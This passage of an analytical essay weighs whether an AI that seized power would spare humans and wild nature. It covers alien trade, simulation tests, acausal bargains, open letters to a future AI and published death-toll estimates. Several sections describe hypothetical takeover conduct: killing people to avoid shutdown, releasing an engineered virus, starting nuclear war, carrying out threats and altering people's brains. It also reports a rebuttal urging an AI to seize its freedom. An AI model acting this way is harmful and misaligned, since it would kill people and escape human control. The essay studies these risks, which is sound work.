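The aliens might not care, because they could judge the AI by how it treated its equals, and many of them might be machines that had got rid of their own makers. Chakrabarti also raises the possibility that aliens are watching and dislike large changes, such as dismantling planets. If so, they evidently tolerate life on Earth, but the AI couldn't be sure they would tolerate a Dyson swarm. This would give it a reason to spare forests as well as people, though there is no evidence that anyone is watching.

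The brain records that Soares thinks an AI might sell to aliens would take up very little room. Suppose each brain needs a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes), or roughly a byte for each connection between its cells. Eight billion brains then come to

8 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ bytes = 8 × 10²⁴ bytes

Researchers have stored data in DNA at about 2 × 10¹⁷ bytes per gram. At that density, a copy of everyone alive would weigh about 40 tonnes if each connection between neurons took one byte. Nobody knows whether one byte is enough, but a spacefaring AI could easily store even a thousand times as much. The prospect of selling these copies therefore gives it a reason to scan people, but not to keep them alive or leave the Earth intact afterwards.

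The buyers of human minds might not be kind, either. Soares expects many bidders, but few friendly ones. One reader of the Redwood Research notes estimates a 5 to 10% chance that trade with aliens would lead an AI to preserve humans. The reader argues that the aliens would have to care about the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

### An AI that might be taking a test

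The idea that a simulation could protect people goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Matolcsi works it out in detail. Suppose that people somewhere build an AI that shares their aims, and that they eventually control a large part of the universe. They use a small part of it to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail to fool a young AI.

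When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people otherwise unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to check whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

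An AI that had taken over the real Earth would see the same things as the simulated ones, so it would have to allow for both possibilities. Let q be the chance that it is in a test, r the reward for passing, and c what it would lose by sparing a real Earth, with r and c both measured as shares of the resources within reach. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it does better by sparing the Earth when

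q × r > (1 − q) × c

Set c at the rough upper figure for keeping the Earth intact, one part in a billion or 20 galaxies.

| Chance of being in a test | Reward needed | Reward in galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billionth | 20 |
| 1% | About 1 ten-millionth | About 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 thousandth | About 20 million |

Ten planets would be far too little, because Matolcsi chose that number for an AI that would lose only one planet by sparing people, and he accepts that the resulting delay could matter much more than the planet. He thinks people would easily agree to give up as much as one part in ten million of their resources to save their friends and families.

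Running more tests wouldn't help much with an AI that calculates like this, because the same budget would have to cover more rewards. Let w be the number of worlds in which people succeed for every world that an AI takes over, and B the share of its resources that each successful world spends on rewards. With N tests per successful world, the odds of being in a test are w × N to 1, and each reward is B ÷ N. The number of tests cancels out, which leaves

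w × B > c

If B is one ten-millionth, people have to succeed in at least one world for every hundred they lose. Matolcsi would still run many tests, because some AIs might not reason this way and might be swayed by thinking they were probably in a simulation.

Soares argues that people couldn't build a convincing simulation with today's technology. Matolcsi agrees, but he has in mind descendants with the resources of whole galaxies, who could control everything the AI saw and perhaps interfere with its reasoning.

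Soares also sees no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to people. The simulators might have some other purpose, and reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would have an unusually good motive to simulate this period. One reader replied that a victorious AI could run simulations too, to reassure its younger self that ignoring people was safe. But it would have to match the descendants' rewards as well as the number of their simulations, and an AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up several planets to gain one.

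Even a sound argument might fail to persuade the AI. Many shrewd people would refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators they had never seen. The argument also does little to protect people during the takeover, even though Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each person killed.

### Bargains without contact

An AI that could work out what the rescuers would do might have a reason to spare life even if it didn't think it was in a test. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who never communicate but can predict one another. The version people usually discuss relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events at the atomic scale split the world into branches. People might build a safe AI in one branch and lose control of their AI in another.

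Suppose the AI in the losing branch wants paperclips. The survivors in the other branch predict whether it will spare its people, and make paperclips on a few of their planets only if they expect it to. The AI predicts this policy and spares its people, because it then gets more paperclips across the two branches. Matolcsi regards this as basically the same bargain as his tests. He admits that the survivors give up planets they could have filled with happy lives.

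Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that, in a big enough universe, many agents reason much as you do, so your decision to respect their values is evidence that they will respect yours. It doesn't require agents to predict particular partners. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks this would give an AI reason to care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation, but Soares says it has always looked like mumbo-jumbo to him.

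Soares doubts that survivors would want to use planets to make paperclips to save people in another branch, when they could use the same planets to create good lives at home. No one alive today could force them to keep a promise to do it, either. One reader of Matolcsi's post compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of their money that way.

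The survivors may also be too few to offer an AI enough to spare humans in other branches. A 20% chance that humanity succeeds doesn't imply that it succeeds in a fifth of all branches. An engineer might be equally unsure whether a bridge will hold a lorry, but if the steel is too thin, the bridge collapses in nearly every branch. Soares suspects that humanity's fate is similarly settled, although nobody yet knows which way. He calculates that if survival depended on 75 coin tosses all coming up heads, the survivors could hardly buy a single star for humans in the other branches with everything they owned.

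The bargain fails well before 75 tosses if sparing the Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources. After 30 tosses, w is slightly less than a billionth, so survivors couldn't offer enough even if they gave everything they had. If they offered one ten-millionth of their resources, they would fall short after seven tosses.

The odds of avoiding a takeover depend on how far back the branches split. Random events at the atomic scale affect which children people conceive, so a branch that split off fifty years ago would have different scientists and politicians. Matolcsi and others argue that if the birth of one good researcher lowers the chance of a takeover by even one in ten billion, the odds can't be as bad as those of winning 75 coin tosses in a row. Soares accepts that branches splitting off earlier might do better, but argues that their people would have less in common with the victims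 and far more lost worlds to rescue. One surviving branch in ten billion would still be too few to give the AI a billionth.

Greenblatt replies that the agents compensating the AI needn't be human. In his notes for Redwood Research, he accepts that nearly everyone might have better uses for their resources, but argues that a tiny fraction willing to do so could be enough. For instance, more competent aliens might care a little about species that had failed. If such civilisations control a thousandth of all resources and spend a hundred-thousandth of their share on these bargains, w × B is about 10⁻⁸, ten times what the AI would lose.

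These inputs are guesses, and nobody knows how to measure w. Soares compares the arrangement to an insurance pool and expects high premiums, because many members would fail in the same way. After he and Matolcsi tried to agree on a bet, he withdrew his objection that rescuers would waste resources on imaginary AIs because they couldn't tell which ones had really existed. He still thinks it is simpler to picture aliens buying people from the AI, with some aliens doing so to honour a bargain and others on a whim.

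### Letters to a future AI

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller used these arguments in an open letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, to ask a future AI to spare humanity. Chakrabarti's letter is a revision of theirs. He hopes it will end up in the text that developers use to train AI systems, though he describes the effort as probably quixotic.

Besides aliens, simulations and other branches, Chakrabarti warns the AI that its makers may have set a trap, or that a rival AI loyal to people may be hiding. The AI might also build successors stronger than itself. The AI would then be safer if AIs had a custom of sparing their makers, and it could help start that custom by sparing people. This wouldn't protect it much if its successors had no reason to follow the custom.

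He asks the AI to let humans survive and to protect the ecological conditions they need. If it insists on destroying the biosphere, he asks it to first make sure that it can restore the Earth. A letter can't make any of these reasons stronger, but an AI could learn from reading one that some people would want to reward it. Matolcsi says this was his main reason for writing his post.

A published rebuttal of the 2023 letter, also partly addressed to the AI, calls the simulation argument a religion aimed at machines, with rewards and punishments that nobody can check. It advises the AI to take the risk and seize its freedom. This is a good reply to simulators who demand lifelong obedience, but it is weaker against Matolcsi's proposal, which would leave the AI free to take the rest of the universe.

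The rebuttal argues more persuasively that most of the letter's reasons don't require billions of people or a living planet. A few thousand people in a space station could serve as a specimen for science or as proof of good conduct. The rebuttal even suggests that an AI might ruin the biosphere to leave human rebels nowhere to live.

### What the payment would buy

Matolcsi has published how many planets he would give an AI, depending on how it treated humans. He would give ten if the AI left people free on Earth, and up to ten more for improvements that the inhabitants didn't mind. He would give two if it saved only a small free population, or if it killed everyone but ran copies of their minds, as long as the copies had real experiences.

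Those prices could lead an AI to choose the copies. Multiply them until an intact Earth earns ten billionths of the reachable resources and uploaded minds earn two. Sparing the Earth costs the AI one billionth, but uploading everyone costs only about a trillionth. If the AI sees a 10% chance that it is in a test, its expected gains in billionths are:

- Intact Earth: 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1
- Uploaded minds: 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.2

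It would therefore upload everyone and use the planet unless it put the chance of a test above about 11% or the payers offered more for the Earth.

Distant rescuers who care only about people might not bargain with the AI at all. Soares suggests that they could simulate the lost people without its help. Those people might wake up somewhere pleasant, but Earth would be gone.

The payments Matolcsi estimates would protect forests only as part of the place where people live, so other agents would have to pay the AI to preserve forests specifically. An agent that wanted to preserve species might be satisfied if the AI kept only their genomes. Others might pay to have the forests cleared, if they thought most wild animals' lives contained more suffering than pleasure.

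## What could survive an AI takeover, and how likely it is

An AI that had taken over could spare some things without sparing everything. For example, it could keep people alive on a ruined Earth, or kill them and preserve the forests.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Does wild nature survive? | Do people's lives go well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in shelters on a ruined Earth | Yes | No | Possibly |
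| Wild nature without people | No | Yes | Nobody is left |
| People on a reserve with no say in their future | Yes | On the reserve, at least | Depends on the AI |
| People altered to suit the AI | Disputed | Possibly | Disputed |

Shelters would delay the AI's expansion less than preserving the whole Earth would. Wild nature could outlast people if the AI killed people as a threat but had no use for the land. On a reserve, people might have forests, villages and enough to eat, while the AI decided how many children they had and what they could build. An AI that wanted grateful humans might rewire everybody's brain or breed a new kind of human. Whether anyone survived this would depend partly on what makes someone the same person.

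Wild nature can also survive to different degrees. *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (Jebari and Sandberg, 2022) distinguishes extinction, in which a species or group dies out, from sterilisation, which permanently ends all life on a planet. Some microbes grow at more than 120°C and others live in rock kilometres underground, so an AI could kill every tree and fish without sterilising the Earth.

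An AI could also keep frozen samples and regrow a forest later. Whether that would preserve the forest is disputed. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, whom Jebari and Sandberg cite, thinks an ecosystem's value depends partly on its particular evolutionary history. On his view, if an AI let the line of descent break and restarted it from the samples, some of the forest's value would be permanently lost.

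### If nobody survives, would nature?

In a 2024 online discussion, an AI safety writer who goes by plex put the chance that nature would survive at under 0.1% if a superintelligence drove humanity extinct. Cotton-Barratt said about 1%, partly because he wasn't sure of his own reasoning. But he put the chance at tens of percent if the AI killed all but a few people.

The answer changes so much because human extinction is evidence about the AI's goals. An AI that cared enough about living things to leave the forests would probably keep some people too, so if nobody is left, the AI probably spares nothing.

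Suppose there are 1,000 takeovers, with these invented results:

- In 297, the AI kills everyone and strips the planet.
- In 3, it kills everyone but leaves the forests.
- In 200, it kills most people but keeps a few, and it leaves the forests in 130 of these.
- In the other 500, most people survive.

Nature survives in 3 of the 300 cases in which everyone dies, or 1%. Among all 500 cases in which at least most people die, it survives in 133, or about 27%. The AIs are the same in both calculations, so plex and Cotton-Barratt could largely agree about AI and still give very different numbers for slightly different questions.

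Neither estimated how likely nature is to survive a takeover, which also depends on how often people survive. Cotton-Barratt's exception is an AI that values conservation but is too weak to be sure of seizing power without killing everyone. Such an AI is possible, but only within a narrow range of both strength and values.

### From motives to a death toll

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give the most detailed estimate of how many people would die, although he warns that they are low-effort and that the topic is very speculative. He starts from his 85% chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive and his 20% chance that impatience, rivalry or neglect defeats it:

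0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

That gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive. This would probably overcome these obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72%.

In the other 28% of cases, industrial expansion would kill most people unless the AI didn't want to expand quickly. Greenblatt lowers the figure slightly to account for that exception, giving a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He expects it to kill about 30% of people on average, with half of that coming from cases of extinction and half from cases in which some people survive.

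An AI might also actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. People feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks most AIs that reflected on such preferences would replace them with something less specific to the people now alive. He estimates an 8% chance that an AI's desire to harm people causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

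That leaves the fighting. If industrial expansion doesn't wipe everyone out, he guesses that the takeover itself kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. The chance of extinction from all causes is then

0.15 + 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.23

which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

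or about half. He doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but his other figures imply something close to it. When there is no extinction, they have industrial expansion killing about 16% of people and the takeover about 21% of the rest, which leaves two-thirds alive.

In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, he later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35%, and the chance that it causes something like extinction to 25%. If his other figures stay the same, the total chance of extinction rises to about a third.

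Greenblatt defines death broadly. It includes changing people without their informed consent until they are extremely different, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. It also includes uploading them against their will, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. Uploads that the AI stores and never runs also count as dead. Extinction requires everyone to die within 300 years because of the takeover.

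In Greenblatt's sense, a prisoner on a reserve would count as a survivor, and so would someone in a shelter on a planet with no other visible life. Half of humanity could therefore survive even if the forests were gone and people had lost their freedom.

### Killing to win

Even an AI that needed only one data centre and didn't want anyone's land might kill billions of people during a takeover if they were likely to switch it off. A very strong AI could disarm them instead, but a weaker one might not be able to. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats.

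Some readers of Greenblatt's notes think he underestimates these deaths. One argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have every reason to release an engineered virus once it had enough robots to manage without people, because this would end the risk of missile strikes, sabotage and a rival AI. Another suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war, since people have already built the weapons and robots would survive the aftermath better than people would.

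Greenblatt replies that human coups kill surprisingly few people, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. One objection is that plotters want a population to rule, whereas an AI with robots wouldn't need one. He also argues that mass killing provokes resistance, so an AI quietly gaining power might do better to wait. By the time it could kill everyone safely, it might no longer gain anything by doing so. He guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

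The more rogue AIs try to seize power, the more likely it is that a pandemic would help at least one of them. Failed attempts can also kill people, so preventing them would save lives even if another AI eventually took over.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. He argues that people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths while they work, but deaths could rise abruptly once they fail. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, of which roughly half kill everyone on board and few kill about half the people.

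The comparison leaves out the AI's choices. Unlike a crashing plane, which can't stop after killing a third of its passengers, an AI could stop killing once people had surrendered.

Wild nature would probably survive the takeover itself much better than people would. A virus that infected only humans would not harm forests, and Jebari and Sandberg say that even the most severe nuclear winter in the scientific literature would not destroy the biosphere. Forests would be in greater danger afterwards, when the AI began to build.

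### Why the estimates are so far apart

All of these estimates assume that a takeover has happened, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die, and about 33% that everyone does |
| Greenblatt, 2023, revised | 40% chance that more than half die, and 20% that more than 99% do |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 50% of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |
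| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Levin, 2026 | About 89% of people die on average |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty that everyone dies |

The biggest disagreement is over whether the AI would have any motive to spare people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes puts the chance of such a motive at no more than 10 to 15%, while Greenblatt puts it at 85%. Most of the reader's estimate comes from trade with aliens, with only about 1% each from values that the AI picked up in training and from bargains with people in other branches of the universe. He argues that if developers could make an AI care about people in a lasting way, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. Using his estimate in Greenblatt's calculation raises the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 28% to about 90%.

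Greenblatt's number also depends heavily on other powerful agents. He attributes perhaps 60% of the AI's motive to trade and 40% to its own values. In the later discussion, he put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at 35%. Somebody who accepted that but dismissed the bargains would get

1 − 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.70

or a 70% chance that industrial expansion kills most people. Much of the apparent optimism about AI is therefore optimism about aliens, simulators and distant survivors.

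Even an AI with a motive to keep people alive might not act on it. Greenblatt assumes that the AI would spend a fixed share of its resources on people, however much it owned. If that kind of caring is rare, his 20% estimate of the chance that the AI's motives wouldn't be enough is too low.

Soares and Greenblatt define survival differently, which accounts for some of the remaining gap between them. Soares says he wouldn't count an "optimized" facsimile of humanity as survival, and he would say that people whose brain records went to aliens had died, whatever happened to the records later. Greenblatt might count some of those people as alive if they woke up and were happy with the result. The two would mostly agree about people who changed beyond recognition without agreeing to it.

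Levin's 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. Across all futures, including those without one, he gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a tiny captive population survives. He gives another 8% to death tolls between 1% and 99%. If half of humanity dies on average in that second group, and every future in these two groups is a takeover but no other future is, the average toll is

(0.29 + 0.5 × 0.08) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89

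This calculation excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone, whereas Greenblatt's definition includes them. Such takeovers could be common. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) made a rough forecast from past events that might resemble the arrival of advanced AI, and found that the expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the chance of human extinction.

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do, because a takeover would be terrible at either 25% or 90% deaths. Christiano says much the same. Shulman objects that most people care a lot more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so it matters whether a prediction of near-certain death is right.

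### What a reserve would have to provide

Zoo animals get regular meals and medical care, and many live longer than their wild relatives, but some pace for hours a day. Humans kept in a reserve could likewise have long lives but little that made them worth living.

*Living with AGI*, a speculative forum post, describes an AI that keeps a small human population as "biological insurance" in case its machines fail. The AI controls the population's size and engineers the people to be content, because happy caretakers are more reliable. The post leaves open whether this would be a dystopia.

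Whether the caretakers are doing well depends on what makes a life good, which philosophers disagree about. If only pleasure matters, they are doing well. If welfare means getting what you want, they may be too, unless wants that the AI installed don't count. If a good life also requires freedom, real achievement and an accurate understanding of the world, they are badly off however cheerful they feel.

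To satisfy all three theories, a reserve would have to give people much more than food and shelter. They would need enough space and company, protection from each other, accurate news about their situation, and work that made a difference to somebody. They would also need to be able to have children, refuse changes to their minds, and alter the rules they lived under.

Most of this would take few resources. Eight billion people each using 10 kilowatts, roughly the American average, would need 80 terawatts, less than a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt says that a patient AI would lose far less by giving people a whole star later on than by accepting the initial delay needed to keep them alive.

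But an AI that could easily make people happy may still not want to. One of Greenblatt's readers imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to people, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing everyone would lose it eight billion points, far more than the Solar System is worth to it, so it would give up the Solar System to avoid killing them. But it would never give people another star, because it would gain more by using the star itself.

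Even that much concern might not save anyone. Eight billion points are worth eight million stars to this AI, and by Ord's figures it would lose that many stars by waiting about a quarter of an hour. To accept a month's delay, it would have to care roughly three thousand times as much about each life.

An AI's reason for keeping people would also affect how they lived. If it kept them to sell to aliens, some buyers might prefer a pristine copy in stasis to people who had changed over a million years in poor conditions. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death. But a buyer could pay for a comfortable zoo without wanting the people in it to govern themselves.

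Self-government would be harder to get than comfort, because people who controlled their own technology could build another AI. Shulman's AI police could manage that risk, and he thinks an AI would give up little by letting people leave the Solar System and use more than primitive technology. Those people could be rich, well educated and free to travel, but they couldn't vote to remove the police.

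### How long an untouched biosphere would last

Even if an AI moved its industry into space and left the Earth alone, the biosphere would eventually die, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. Jebari and Sandberg reviewed published estimates of how long the biosphere has left and concluded that 800 million years is a plausible minimum and 1.2 billion a plausible median.

Plants might run out of carbon dioxide before the heat killed them. A warmer, wetter climate makes rocks weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, and eventually too little would be left for photosynthesis. As the Sun kept brightening, more water would evaporate, and the vapour would trap more heat. Ultraviolet light would split water vapour high in the atmosphere, the hydrogen would escape into space, and the oceans would eventually disappear. In one model that Jebari and Sandberg cite, animals and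 plants die out in 0.8 to 1.2 billion years and the last bacteria in about 1.6 billion.

A civilisation could delay this with a sunshade. The sunlight reaching the Earth will increase by 9.6% over the next billion years, and Jebari and Sandberg calculate that adding about one panel of 100 by 100 metres each year would offset this increase. They give the panel's weight as 15 kilograms, but their figure of two billion tonnes for an Earth-sized shade implies about 150 kilograms. Either weight would be trivial for an AI that could build a Dyson swarm. But somebody would have to repair the shade and keep it from drifting out of line.

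Jebari and Sandberg address ecocentrists, who hold that ecosystems matter for their own sake, and some of whom would welcome the collapse of industrial society. They argue that ecocentrists should want civilisation to survive because only it can save the biosphere from the Sun. They accept that the argument reverses if civilisation is more likely to destroy the biosphere than to extend its life. They think this unlikely, and Jebari told the Institute for Futures Studies' *Humanity* that no currently known technology could destroy the whole biosphere. An AI that could dismantle planets, however, would have such technology.

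A billion-year limit matters more to an AI that wants nature to last as long as possible than to people worried about the next few centuries. Matolcsi's test would require an AI to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. By the end of that time, never interfering could kill everything the AI had spared. The AI would have to stay and maintain the sunshade, or leave behind machines that could.
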